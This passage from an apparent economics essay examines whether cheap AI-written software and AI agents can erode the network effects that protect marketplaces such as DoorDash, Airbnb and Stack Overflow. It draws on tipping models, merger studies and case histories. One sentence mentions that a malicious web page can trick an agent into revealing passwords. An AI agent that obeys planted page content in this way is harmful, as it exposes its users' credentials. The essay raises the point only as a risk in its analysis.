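| Total with the new software cost | $750.2 million | $15.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Fall in the total | 2.6% | 57% | 79% |

Almost free software barely lowers the cost of competing with the national marketplace, but it removes most of the cost of competing with the tool. This fits the fear that simple business software is the most exposed to new competitors.

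The middle column is less favorable to the platforms. A diner in Denver gains nothing from a restaurant in Boston, so a delivery company's network is a collection of local ones, and a challenger in a single city saves more than half the cost. Cheap code could therefore produce many small local rivals even if it produces no new national one. Each would still need $15 million and would lack the national advertising and restaurant-chain contracts that a bigger company can spread over many cities.

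The budget's reliability depends mainly on the cost of recruitment. That cost would have to fall by a factor of nearly forty before the cheaper software halved the cost of entering all fifty cities. But the budget also assumes that everyone stays once recruited. If half of the diners used their vouchers and left, the newcomer would have to recruit twice as many diners, and recruitment would cost $1.25 billion instead of $750 million.

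### How an established platform can raise the bar

So far, the model has assumed a city with no delivery app. In a city where DoorDash already operates, a diner who joins the newcomer's app gains only what that app offers beyond DoorDash's, so b is smaller. If b falls from 3 to 2, critical mass rises from 25 to 50 percent, and the cost of recruitment doubles to $30 million a city. If b falls to 1.5, critical mass reaches 100 percent. A copied app is at a particular disadvantage because it is designed to offer the same thing as the original.

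Expectations make this worse, because people decide whether to join a platform based on how many users they think it has or soon will have. If a newcomer has 30 percent of the restaurants but diners believe it has 20, only 10 percent of the diners will want to join. An established company can cheaply encourage such doubts, for example by announcing a new feature or a bigger loyalty scheme just before the rival opens.

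Exclusive contracts are a more direct obstacle, and Armstrong and Wright examine their use to prevent multi-homing. Suppose DoorDash had exclusive contracts with 40 percent of a city's restaurants. With b back at 3, the newcomer's critical mass would rise to about 32 percent of diners and 27 percent of all restaurants, or nearly half of the restaurants still free to sign. At the earlier prices, recruitment would cost about $18 million instead of $15 million, a fairly small increase. The contracts would do more damage if they covered the restaurants diners most want, since 40 percent of restaurants can easily account for most orders.

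An established platform can also cut its prices, but its size makes this expensive. If it handles a million orders a month in a city, lowering the delivery fee by $2 costs it $2 million a month. A newcomer with 50,000 orders can match the cut for $100,000. The large company may still do it, hoping the losses will deter investors from funding a challenge in the next city.

### What else a marketplace supplies

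Even a platform with plenty of users needs more than an app. A delivery company has to collect the diner's money, pay the restaurant and the courier, and deal with stolen cards. It has to decide who pays when a meal arrives cold or doesn't arrive, and it needs insurance in case a courier knocks someone over. It also needs enough couriers, and has to plan so that they are in the right places on a wet Friday evening.

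Many of these services let strangers trade. The encyclopedia entry *Two-sided platforms* (2024) lists rating and review systems among the ways marketplaces govern what happens on them.

 

A newcomer can easily copy the program that collects a marketplace's restaurant ratings, but customers left those ratings over many years. The restaurants on the new marketplace all start without any.

These services protect an established platform less than its users do, because a newcomer can buy some of them. Payment companies process cards for anyone, and insurers cover new firms, though perhaps at a higher price until those firms have a claims history. AI will probably make complaints cheaper to handle, too. But cheap software doesn't remove the cost of refunds and accidents, which grows with the number of orders.

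### Can a newcomer pay its way in?

Critical mass is an obstacle that money can overcome. If a platform full of users would be profitable enough, investors should be willing to spend the $750 million on vouchers and sales staff.

DoorDash itself entered the market this way. When it started in 2013, Grubhub had been taking restaurant orders online for nine years, but by 2020 DoorDash was the larger of the two in the United States. Investors covered its years of losses, though not all of that money went on attracting users. DoorDash also supplied couriers, so it could sign up restaurants that had never delivered, while Grubhub had mostly passed orders to restaurants with their own drivers. Its success shows that a company with a new service and a lot of money can beat an established network, but a copied app provides neither.

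One successful platform is also weak evidence about the odds of success. Boudreau, a business scholar at Northeastern University, writes that most platform ventures fail to take off, and that the theoretical explanation is people's reluctance to join a platform without many users. Most new businesses of other kinds fail too, so network effects can't be the only cause. The failures still matter to an investor deciding whether to fund the next attempt.

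The budget can be used to estimate how much protection this leaves. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year and are certain of success, spending $770 million to enter the fifty cities makes sense only if it brings in at least $77 million a year. If they think the chance of success is one in four, a successful entry has to bring in about $308 million a year. An established platform can earn at least that much before a rival finds it worth attacking, and probably more, since two competing apps will earn less than one did alone. Almost free software would lower the figure only to $300 million. If recruiting diners and restaurants also became ten times cheaper, it would fall to about $30 million.

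## When do network effects leave one winner, and how strong are they in practice?

When two delivery apps compete in a city, network effects draw users towards the bigger one, while differences in taste keep some users on the smaller one. A simple model shows which effect is stronger, and so whether the city has room for both apps. Measurements from real marketplaces are scarce, and most suggest that network effects are too weak to produce a monopoly by themselves.

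### The tipping condition

Suppose two platforms charge the same price and each user chooses one of them. The economist Harold Hotelling pictured this kind of choice as a street with a shop at each end. Users live all along the street, and the further they live from a platform, the less they like it, perhaps because of its design or its choice of restaurants. If the street is one unit long, a user at distance x from platform A values the two platforms at

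A: b·s − t·x

B: b·(1 − s) − t·(1 − x)

Here s is A's current share of users. The network benefit, b, is how much more a platform is worth with everyone on it than with no one. The strength of tastes, t, is how much more A's keenest fan values A than B when the platforms are equally big.

A user chooses A if the first value is larger, which is true for everyone whose x is below 1/2 + b(2s − 1)/(2t). Because users live evenly along the street, that number is also A's share in the next round:

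next share = 1/2 + b(2s − 1)/(2t)

The share cannot go below 0 or above 1. Subtracting a half from both sides shows that A's lead over an even split is multiplied by b/t each round. If b is less than t, the lead shrinks and the market stays shared, but if b is greater than t, the lead grows until A has everyone.

A market can have network effects without ending in a monopoly. Suppose t is $3 and A starts with 60 percent of users. If b is $2, A's share falls to 56.7 percent, then 54.4 percent, and keeps moving towards half. If b is $4, A's share rises to 63.3 percent, then 67.8 percent, and reaches 100 percent in the sixth round.

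A market that doesn't tip can still be lopsided. Suppose everyone finds A $0.50 better than its rival for a reason unrelated to its size, such as a lower delivery fee. A would settle at 58 percent of the market without network effects, but at 75 percent with b at $2, because each user it wins makes it more attractive to the next. So a company may hold three quarters of a market because network effects have magnified a modest advantage, and it could lose much of that share if a rival matched its fee.

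A monopoly in the second market would be harder to attack, but not impossible. When b is $4, a newcomer with an equally good product at the same price wins no users. But if people think its product is better by more than $1, the difference between b and t, those whose tastes suit it best join even before it has other users, and in the model everyone else follows. The seller of an exact copy would have to charge over $1 less than the monopolist to get the same result.

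### Why real markets tip less easily

The formula assumes that each user chooses one platform, but many restaurants and drivers use several. Suppose diners care about the number of restaurants, a share m of restaurants is on both apps, and the rest split between the apps in the same proportion as the diners. The larger app then has an advantage only in restaurants that use one app, so b shrinks to b(1 − m). With b at $4 and t at $3, the market stops tipping once more than a quarter of restaurants are on both apps. If all restaurants are on both, diners have no reason to prefer the larger app because each offers the same choice.

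Online users can reach a competing platform with a click, but switching between physical marketplaces was harder. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Some Platforms Are Better Than Others* points out that a shopping mall's customers were miles from the next mall and its shops had signed long leases.

The formula also assumes that every extra user is worth as much as the last. In ride-hailing, the benefit of more drivers levels off once waits are short. If free cars are scattered at random over an area, halving the average distance to the nearest one takes four times as many cars. Suppose that 100 free cars mean an eight-minute wait. If the area has 2,000 free cars and the leader has 80 percent of them, its riders wait two minutes and its rival's riders wait four. To someone who values their time at $20 an hour, the difference is worth 67 cents, so a small discount would cancel it. But if the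 same area has only 20 free cars, the same split means waits of 20 and 40 minutes, a difference worth almost $7. A thinly populated area can therefore end up with one app even when a crowded area with the same apps and the same kind of riders keeps both.

A larger platform can be worse for its users if it becomes congested, as when diners compete for the same couriers at busy times. A larger selection can also be harder to search. *Dog Eat Dog* (Farronato, Fong and Fradkin, 2022) describes a study by Li and Netessine of a short-term rental site that took in listings from elsewhere. Afterwards, a much smaller share of enquiries led to a match, which Li and Netessine attributed to the difficulty of searching. Platforms can reduce both problems by paying couriers more at busy times or by ranking listings better, but this costs money.

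### Local and global networks

The location of other users also matters. In *Why Some Platforms Thrive … and Others Don’t* (Harvard Business Review), Zhu and Iansiti list "clustering" among the network features that determine how well a platform can fight off rivals. A clustered network consists of many small groups whose members deal mostly with each other. Ride-hailing is the usual example, and home rental is a useful contrast.

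If a Chicago resident takes 95 percent of their rides in the city, a new company can serve nearly all of those rides by recruiting drivers only there, and Uber's drivers in other countries give Uber little advantage. But a Chicago resident who rents homes on holiday wants hosts in other places, and in different ones each year. If these trips are spread evenly over fifty cities, a rental site with hosts in only one of them is useful for 2 percent of the trips. The site has to recruit hosts in many places before it is much use to travellers from any one of them.

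Fixed costs add to the difference. MIT Sloan Management Review's *All Platforms Are Not Equal* says that a ride-hailing company can be viable in a large city with less than 20 percent of the market, while Airbnb's competitors need far higher shares to break even. It concludes from this that Uber will permanently face five or more competitors, which is too strong because the figure only shows how many companies a city could support. Uber and Lyft have shared most of the American market for years.

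Didi, the leading ride-hailing company in China, shows how soon a challenger can appear. Zhu and Iansiti recount that it merged with its domestic rival Kuaidi in 2015, pushed Uber out of the country after an expensive fight, and was handling 25 million trips a day in 2016. It then cut its subsidies to drivers and passengers. In early 2018, as Didi was nearing profitability, Meituan began offering rides. Meituan had a large business in food delivery, cinema tickets and travel, so it could advertise rides to people who already used its app. Didi still remained the largest company in the market for years afterwards.

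Food delivery is even more local, although one contract with a national restaurant chain can bring a platform hundreds of restaurants in many cities at once.

### How strong are network effects when economists measure them?

Network effects are hard to measure because a good platform also attracts users for other reasons. If sales and user numbers rise together, the added users may have caused the sales, or a price cut may have caused both. Economists have dealt with this by building detailed models of a market or by studying events that suddenly changed a platform's size.

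The clearest case of tipping comes from a model of the 1990s game console market, in which Sony's PlayStation competed with the Nintendo 64. In *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta (2008) used sales data to estimate how much buyers valued a wider choice of games. They then simulated the competition 5,000 times for each of several strengths of this preference.

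The first test used two identical consoles. At a quarter, a half and three quarters of the estimated strength of the network effect, the leading console had between 50.2 and 50.6 percent of users after 25 months. At full strength, its average share jumped to 83.3 percent. The tipping formula predicts such a jump when b passes t.

When the simulations included the real differences between the consoles, the strength of the network effect also changed which console won. The Nintendo 64 cost $122 to make, against $147 for the PlayStation, and it always led when network effects were weaker, with 55 to 59 percent of users. At full strength, the leader had about 83 percent of users, and in 84 percent of the simulations that leader was Sony's PlayStation, which attracted more games. Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance*, a summary of the research, reports that the PlayStation had 285 games by June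 1997 and the Nintendo 64 had 17. Sony had charged developers half the royalty that Nintendo did. Network effects raised the leader's share by at least 23 percentage points compared with simulations in which buyers cared less about games or about the future.

This result depends on how much buyers value future benefits, which the economists assumed rather than estimated. The simulated market tipped when buyers valued a benefit one month away at 90 percent of the same benefit today, but not when they valued it at 80 percent. Even the 90 percent figure implies that a benefit a year away is worth only 28 percent as much as one today. Most people are probably more patient than that, which in this model would favour tipping. But the model leaves out lasting differences in taste and households that own more than one console, both of which would help keep a market shared. Dubé and colleagues warn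 against using the simulations to explain what happened to Sony and Nintendo.

A games console, unlike a delivery app, has a global network, because a developer in Tokyo can sell the same game to players everywhere. Buying a second console also costs much more than installing a second app.

#### The merger of two pet-sitting marketplaces

The best evidence on a local marketplace comes from the merger of Rover and DogVacay, the two largest American websites for finding dog sitters. Rover announced in March 2017 that it was buying DogVacay, and by early July it had closed DogVacay's site and invited its users to move to Rover. Farronato and colleagues obtained both companies' booking records, so they could see what happened when the two networks became one.

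Rover and DogVacay had been strong in different places before they merged. In 2016 Rover had about 54 percent of the bookings by value in the average postal area. The merger changed little in areas where Rover already had more than 80 percent, but Rover suddenly gained many sitters and owners in areas where DogVacay had been strong. The economists matched each area where DogVacay had been strong with a Rover-dominated area that had a similar number of sitters, and compared how bookings changed.

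Owners who already used Rover made 26 percent more bookings, relative to the matched areas, where Rover had held less than a fifth of the market, and about 17 percent more where it had held between 20 and 60 percent. The increase was larger where more people arrived from DogVacay, which is good evidence of a network effect. The increase came from more owners looking for a sitter, and their requests were no more likely to succeed than before.

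But many DogVacay users did not move to Rover. After the closure, owners who had used DogVacay booked about 30 percent less often than similar owners who had used Rover. These losses cancelled the gains. If one large network were much better than two smaller ones, total bookings should have risen most where the companies had been evenly matched. Farronato and colleagues found only a small increase there, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Where Rover's share had been below 40 percent, total bookings may have fallen by about 7.5 percent.

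In *Debunking the Myth of Network Effects*, a later article for general readers, Farronato argues that these results cast doubt on the idea that such markets end up with one winner. But the merger study is about whether users are better off with one platform, which is a slightly different question, because a market could end up with one winner even if nobody gained from it.

In the street model, when two equal platforms merge, the network benefit to each user rises from b/2 to b. But users have to travel further along the street on average, so the average loss from poor fit rises from t/4 to t/2. The gain and the loss cancel if b is half of t, whereas the market tips to one platform only if b is greater than t. If the pet-sitting merger left users no better off on average, the network effect there was only about half as strong as it would have to be to produce a monopoly.

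That estimate is rough, and probably a little low. About half of all bookings in 2016 were between owners and sitters who had dealt with each other before. They could arrange the next stay by phone and avoid a commission of about 20 percent, so some of the missing bookings probably still took place. DogVacay users also had to set up a new account and find their old sitter again, and in the data that trouble looks like a difference in taste. But people who had never used either site, and so had no old sitter to find, did not book more after the merger either.

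The history of the two companies also fits a market that doesn't tip. DogVacay took an early lead in overnight boarding, its main business, and lost it to Rover around March 2015. In areas where Rover had taken the first booking, its share in 2016 was only about 7 percent higher than elsewhere. If b had been greater than t, those early leads should have grown into local monopolies.

Some areas did have a dominant company, and these areas tended to be more rural and less densely populated. The waiting-time example predicts this for thin markets, though one company can also appear dominant by chance in an area with few bookings.

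#### Odd jobs and shared bikes

If a marketplace has network effects in matching, doubling the number of people on both sides should more than double the number of deals. Suppose 100 people post jobs, 100 people look for work, and they agree on 60 jobs. With 200 on each side, everyone has more options, so they might agree on 140. Cullen and Farronato (2021), in *Outsourcing Tasks Online*, looked for this effect on TaskRabbit, where people hire others for jobs such as cleaning or moving furniture. They found that doubling both sides only doubled the number of deals, to 120 in this example, so each customer's chance of finding someone stayed the same.

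They also found that when demand doubled, the same workers quickly took on almost twice as many jobs, and prices hardly rose. TaskRabbit grew fastest in cities where customers and workers lived close together and asked for similar kinds of jobs. Cullen and Farronato conclude that several competing companies may survive in such a market in the long run. Their test covers only the number of matches, so a bigger marketplace could still offer better workers or more reliable reviews.

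Other researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. According to the review by Farronato and colleagues, doubling the number of participants on both sides does not more than double the matches in home rental or online dating, but there is evidence that it does in ride-hailing. This is compatible with the argument that home rental is better protected than ride-hailing, because the studies measure matching within a marketplace that already operates, whereas Airbnb's advantage is that it has hosts in so many places. A traveller notices that advantage only when a smaller site has no listings in the city they want to visit.

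In bike sharing, a competitor's arrival helped the company that was already in the market. *Market‐expanding or Market‐stealing?* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2021) studies two companies whose bikes didn't have to be returned to a dock. It compares cities that the second company entered at different times with 23 cities that it never entered. Where the second company entered, the first served more trips, earned more per trip and put more bikes on the street, and each bike was used more. The first company lost some existing riders to the newcomer but gained a larger number of new ones.

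If network effects had been pushing these cities towards a single company, the second company's arrival should have hurt the first. One possible explanation is that people only take up bike-sharing when they can count on finding a bike nearby, and a second company's bikes make that easier if riders use both apps. But the result comes from a new service that many people had yet to try. In a city where most people who want a delivery app already have DoorDash, a second app would find fewer new customers and have to take more of its customers from DoorDash.

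### How eBay lost China

A dominant marketplace can also lose nearly everything. In 2003 eBay completed its purchase of EachNet, which had most of China's online auction market. The same year Alibaba, then known for a website where Chinese factories found wholesale buyers, opened a rival called Taobao. Taobao was far ahead by the end of 2006, when eBay closed its main Chinese site and handed the business to a joint venture with a local company.

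Several things made this possible. Taobao charged sellers nothing, while eBay charged fees for most of this period. Sellers could list the same goods on both sites, so they could try Taobao without giving up their customers on eBay. Alibaba could afford to run Taobao at a loss. It also added a chat tool that let buyers and sellers bargain, and a payment service that held the buyer's money until the goods arrived, which mattered to people who had never bought from a stranger online. eBay moved its Chinese site onto its international system, which made the site slower and less suited to local users.

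The most important condition was probably the rapid growth of China's internet population. Suppose the leading site has 90 of the first 100 users, and 400 more people come online over the next few years, with 320 choosing the rival and 80 the leader. The leader's share falls from 90 to 34 percent even if none of its original users leaves. An established network is a strong advantage only when it is large compared with the number of people still to join.

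eBay's defeat therefore says less about a mature market. A company that wanted to do the same to DoorDash in an American city would have to win over people who already have a working delivery app. It could still copy the parts of Taobao's strategy that don't depend on growth, by charging restaurants nothing and letting them stay on DoorDash while they try the new service.

### Which marketplaces are well protected?

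AI agents aside, a marketplace's network protects it best when users need people in many places, joining a second platform is expensive, and extra participants keep adding value. The table applies these tests to several kinds of platform. The ratings in the last column are judgements, because nobody has measured all these markets the same way.

| Platform | Where users need others to be | What limits the leader's advantage | Protection from network effects |
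|---|---|---|---|
| Home rental | Many cities and countries | Hosts can list on several sites | Strong |
| Game consoles | Anywhere in the world | Each new generation of consoles reopens the contest | Strong while a generation lasts |
| Ride-hailing in a small town | The same town | A rival can still pay drivers to switch | Strong, but there is little to earn |
| Ride-hailing in a big city | The same city | Waits are short on every app, and drivers use several | Weak |
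| Food delivery in a big city | A few miles away | Restaurants and diners can use several apps | Weak to moderate |
| Pet-sitting and cleaning | The same neighbourhood | Customers return to the same person and can deal directly | Weak |

For food delivery, this rating concerns only the pull of a larger network. A city can have room for a second delivery company and still be expensive to enter because recruiting is costly. That expense is a weaker form of protection, but it is enough for the case for the platforms, which concerns newcomers with little more than a copied app. Against a well-funded rival such as Meituan or Alibaba, DoorDash would have to rely more on its other advantages, including short delivery routes and its contracts with restaurant chains.

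## Can AI agents recruit, replace or move a marketplace's users?

The case for the platforms depends on recruiting users remaining expensive even when software is cheap to build. But much of that expense pays for office work. When a delivery company opens in a new city, its staff look up restaurants, write to them, type in their menus, answer their questions and chase them for bank details. AI agents can do a growing share of this. If they can do most of it, AI lowers the cost of recruiting users as well as the cost of building software, and a copied app might not stay empty for long.

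### Which network effects can agents reproduce?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make this objection most fully in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect AI to make almost any task with a measurable result cheap, but they think people will still need time to check whether the result is any good. How well a network protects its owner then depends on what the network has accumulated.

"Execution-grade" network effects come from having many listings, profiles and transactions, and from the data these provide for matching buyers with sellers. Catalini and colleagues consider these effects fragile. If a marketplace sells digital goods, such as stock illustrations, agents can make the goods, so a newcomer could open with a million pictures without recruiting any illustrators. Agents can't make homes or restaurants, but they can copy a host's listing to a second rental site, keep the two calendars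 in sync and answer guests' messages, so the host can use both sites for little more effort than one.

"Verification-grade" network effects come from records of how past deals turned out, including disputes and frauds. Each settled case makes a similar one quicker to settle. In slightly simplified notation, the cost of checking a transaction is

cost = w·t / (S·χ)

Here w is the wage of the person who checks it, t is the time it takes to find out what happened, S is that person's experience, and χ is how much the platform's past cases speed up the work. Suppose a complaint about a meal costs a new company $10 to settle, while an established company with twice the χ spends only $5. If one order in fifty leads to a complaint, the records of past cases save the established company 10 cents an order. Judging by these invented figures, such records probably do little to protect a business that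 sells $30 meals. They matter more in home rental, where one bad guest can do thousands of dollars of damage. The saving is an economy of scale, and it becomes a network effect only when safer trading attracts more people.

Catalini and colleagues argue that the most durable network effects come from shared norms, a community's beliefs about who belongs and what counts as legitimate. Their main example is Bitcoin. Anyone can copy its program and public ledger, but not the general agreement that the original is the one that counts, and the copies have stayed economically marginal.

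DoorDash looks fairly vulnerable under this classification. Agents can copy its listings, its dispute records are worth only a little per order, and few diners feel part of a community. Its best defence is that nobody can fake a restaurant's cooking. The classification is based on reasoning and examples, not measurements.

### How much could agents lower critical mass?

In the earlier model, critical mass was c/(b − 1), where b is the value of a full platform and c is the burden of joining. With b at 3 and c at 0.5, critical mass was 25 percent. If agents fill in the forms, copy the menus and learn the new app for the diner, so that c falls to 0.1, critical mass falls to 5 percent. Recruiting in the invented city then costs the newcomer $3 million instead of $15 million, and fifty cities cost $150 million instead of $750 million.

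This would expose established platforms to many more challengers. On the earlier assumptions about returns and risk, a prospective income of about $60 million a year would justify entering the fifty cities, down from about $308 million.

A fall to 0.1 is a generous assumption, though, because the burden of joining includes any fee, which an agent can't remove. For a restaurant, it also includes handling another stream of orders when the kitchen is busy.

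An established app also raises critical mass. When its presence lowered b to 1.5, critical mass was 100 percent. With agents it would be 20 percent, and the fifty-city cost would be $600 million. Agents still save four fifths of the cost, but the newcomer has to spend almost as much as it would have spent in cities with no delivery app and without using agents.

Agents would also lower the threshold for every newcomer at once. If thirty apps list the same restaurants, each offers little that the others lack, so b is small for all of them. In the model, a platform with b below 1 shrinks whatever its size. To survive, Citrini's thirty rival apps therefore need something beyond easy joining, such as diners' agents that spread orders across all of them.

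The calculation also assumes that every account belongs to a real diner or restaurant. Catalini and colleagues distinguish gross participation, N, from verified participation, N_V:

N_V = ρ·N

Here ρ is the share of activity that the platform can confirm as genuine. Agents can raise N at almost no cost, but this does not raise N_V unless real people then join. If only a fifth of the accounts are genuine, the newcomer needs 25 percent gross participation to reach 5 percent verified participation. If it spends as much to recruit each fake account as each real one, for example by sending bots $40 in vouchers, its bill returns to $750 million and it saves nothing.

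The newcomer can check people's identities, but checks make joining more of a nuisance. If the checks raise c from 0.1 to 0.2, critical mass doubles to 10 percent. Reaching that share is still much cheaper than paying for bots.

| Situation | Critical mass (genuine users) | Recruiting bill for 50 cities |
|---|---|---|
| No rival app, no agents | 25% | $750 million |
| No rival app, agents help people join | 5% | $150 million |
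| The same, but four accounts in five are fake | 5% | $750 million |
| The same, but identity checks keep out the fakes | 10% | $300 million |
| Strong rival app, no agents | 100% | $3 billion |
| Strong rival app, agents help people join | 20% | $600 million |

Fake accounts could help a newcomer in one way, because an app that looks busy may attract users who would ignore an empty one. This would not work for long in food delivery, because fake restaurants can't fill orders.

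Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how far gross and verified participation can differ. In early February 2026 it advertised 1.5 million agents. Fortune reported that the security company Wiz had traced them to roughly 17,000 people, and that the site could not distinguish an AI agent from a person running a script. Counted in people, ρ was about 1 percent. A few days later, Fortune reported that a Wiz researcher said he had told his agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million total includes those accounts, most of it came from one man's test. Moltbook is an extreme case because it invited bots, whereas most marketplaces try to keep them out.

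### Can agents move users between platforms?

A newcomer doesn't have to win people away from an established platform if those people can easily use both. Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that agents will make this possible even if the established platform doesn't cooperate. An agent can convert data from one company's format to another's, a job that used to require programmers. If a platform offers no connection for other companies' software, an agent can click through its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites, the best success rate rose from about 9 percent in 2023 to 71.6 percent in January 2026, compared with about 78 percent for people.

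A restaurant's agent could copy the menu from its DoorDash page to a new app, mark a dish as sold out on both, and send orders from both apps to one printer. In the earlier tipping example, the two apps continued to share the market once more than a quarter of restaurants were on both, and agents like this could easily push the proportion above that.

The restaurant's menu can move, but its DoorDash customers don't come with it, so Marro and Torr go too far when they describe the likely result as "killing" traditional network effects. Catalini and colleagues make the same point about social networks, where an agent can export a list of friends but can't make them follow. But the agent can post to both networks and collect the replies in one place, so nobody has to persuade a whole group to move on the same day.

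Agents may do more to reduce switching costs. Like Immerman and Rodriguez, Catalini and colleagues expect agents to handle the move from one supplier to another. They think this will weaken the old supplier's hold on its customers, except where a mistake would be expensive, as in a tax filing.

Marro and Torr also describe several risks. A malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing passwords. An agent moving data between apps can leave out a field or match the wrong columns without anyone noticing, which would be dangerous if a menu lost its allergy warnings. Companies may come to rely on a tangle of AI-written connections that break when a website changes. Many platforms forbid automated access, and the law on this is unsettled. Users who leave one platform could also become dependent on the company that runs their agent, which might favour businesses that pay it.

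They think engineers and regulators can solve these problems. That may be right, but an agent that succeeds on 71.6 percent of tasks still fails more than one in four. Newer agents probably do better, but WebArena's websites don't try to block agents, and DoorDash might.

### How AI can damage a network from within

Agents can also harm a platform, because they can write plausible reviews, listings and posts in any quantity. Catalini and colleagues argue that beyond some point each additional one makes a network less valuable. They think AI spam is worse than older spam because so many agents run on the same few models. Mistakes and junk from many different people tend to cancel out, but agents that behave alike exploit the same weaknesses in a ranking system and can make an invented trend look real. People who do good work then leave because nobody can pick it out, and the genuine share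 of the network falls further.

Spammers already use AI this way. Marro and Torr cite AkiraBot, a program that used OpenAI's models to write its messages, got past the puzzles meant to stop bots, and spammed more than 80,000 websites.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model the harm to buyers. A buyer who cares about quality to degree v, and who buys something of quality q at price p, gains

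v·q − p − β·ln(1 + η·D)

D is the amount of AI-made content on the market, η scales it, and β is how much this clutter bothers buyers. Cheaper AI lowers prices but increases D. If β is above a threshold, the harm from clutter outweighs the benefit of lower prices, some of the buyers who care most about quality give up, and total welfare falls.

The model doesn't show how much clutter bothers real buyers. It also applies the same penalty to everyone, though a platform with good filters would spare its users much of the clutter. Established marketplaces can build such filters from years of fraud records, so a flood of fakes could strengthen them against newcomers.

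The relaunch of Digg fits that possibility. Digg was a popular news-sharing site in the 2000s. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian and reopened it to compete with Reddit. According to TechSpot, the open test version launched on 14 January 2026 and closed on 14 March. Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed "an unprecedented bot problem", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and hired outside specialists, Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Digg*, but automated posts, comments and votes still destroyed the trust the site needed.

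A chief executive has good reason to blame bots rather than a weak product, and *Digg Relaunch Fails* (sdinfoserv, 2026) notes that the site had also struggled to gain traction. But the spam did begin within hours, because Google still gave weight to links from Digg. AI seems to have made the cold-start problem worse for this newcomer.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best-measured case of AI drawing users away from a network is Stack Overflow, a free website where programmers answer each other's questions. It has a cross-side network effect, since people with questions want many experts on the site, and experts want questions worth answering. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, programmers could get an answer without asking another person.

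In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. They chose its Russian version and a Chinese equivalent because ChatGPT is officially unavailable in Russia and China, and two mathematics forums because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent relative to these sites. The true effect is probably larger, because ChatGPT must have drawn some people away from the comparison sites too. Posts about the most widely used programming languages tended to fall furthest, perhaps because ChatGPT had the most examples of those languages to learn from.

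The site has since lost nearly all its new questions. PPC Land (2026) gives totals from Stack Overflow's own database:

| Year | New questions | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

The count was 1,442 in July 2026, down from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014. It excludes people who only read the site's archive, which may still have a large audience.

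AI didn't start Stack Overflow's decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates it to about 2014, and new users had long complained about hostile moderators. But the site still received 1.3 million questions in 2022, so the moderators can't explain much of the decline after that. *Coding Alone?* also finds a retreat from public discussion on GitHub, where how much programmers produce has become less closely tied to how much they take part in reviews and comments.

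The critical mass model shows how a network can lose all its users even without a rival network for them to join. Suppose everyone is on the site, with b at 3 and c at 0.5, and a chatbot then supplies most of what people came for, so b falls to 1.4. Only 90 percent still want to be there. Once the others leave, the network effect makes the site worth less to those who remain, and the share falls at an increasing rate, to 76 percent, then 56, 29 and zero. Stack Overflow's losses also grew faster each year, as the model predicts, although yearly improvements in chatbots alone could have produced the same pattern.

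Researchers disagree about who left. Burtch, Lee and Chen found in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024) that questions came increasingly from older accounts, which suggests that newer users had gone. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell about as much among beginners as among people with more than 100 posts. They counted answers as well as questions and grouped people by number of posts rather than age of account, which may explain the difference.

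In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) separated people who had mostly answered questions from those who had mostly asked them. In the year after ChatGPT's release, the answerers posted fewer answers. The askers posted more answers, which increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, but questioners accepted a smaller share of them. Among the askers, gross participation rose while average quality seems to have fallen, much as Catalini and colleagues would expect.

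The questions that remained were harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of advanced questions rose from 15 percent to 53.8 percent, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to under 7 percent. If the same percentages applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,700 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025. Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex knowledge persists is therefore true only of its share of questions.

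Knowledge at Wharton describes research with another encouraging result. In data up to 2023, questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,672 a month, after ChatGPT's release. By July 2026, however, the whole site was receiving fewer than 1,672 questions a month.

Burtch and colleagues estimate that Stack Overflow lost about 12 percent of its daily visitors after ChatGPT's release, but they found no drop in posting in Reddit's programming communities over the same months. They credit Reddit's stronger social bonds, which would support the claim that shared norms protect a network well. But their data end in March 2023, less than four months after the release, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now.

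How easily AI can replace a marketplace's users depends on what they supply. ChatGPT could replace the people on Stack Overflow because they supplied text. It can't cook a meal or carry it across town, so DoorDash's network is much safer. A marketplace for translators, illustrators or programmers is closer to Stack Overflow.

### What if the sellers are AI agents?

A freelance marketplace might survive by listing AI agents as workers. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated such a market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve at one type of job. The platform favors agents with good ratings and low prices, and the quality of an agent's work affects its later ratings.

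An agent can work on many jobs at once, while a human freelancer has limited hours. When Chiu and colleagues allowed agents to do this, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and approaches 1 if one participant has everything. With a single type of job, the coefficient was 0.70 and one agent could dominate the market. With 64 types, each with its own ratings, the coefficient fell to 0.24 and different agents led in different niches. The 100 agents in this test acted at random, so the results come from the market's rules rather than the agents' strategies.

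The work was more evenly spread when the researchers used eight real language models and two simple programs with fixed rules. The two most successful models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, each won about 15 percent of the market. This is weak evidence against dominance because each agent could take at most three of the sixteen jobs listed in a round, or about 19 percent. Chiu and colleagues warn against reading any of their results as forecasts.

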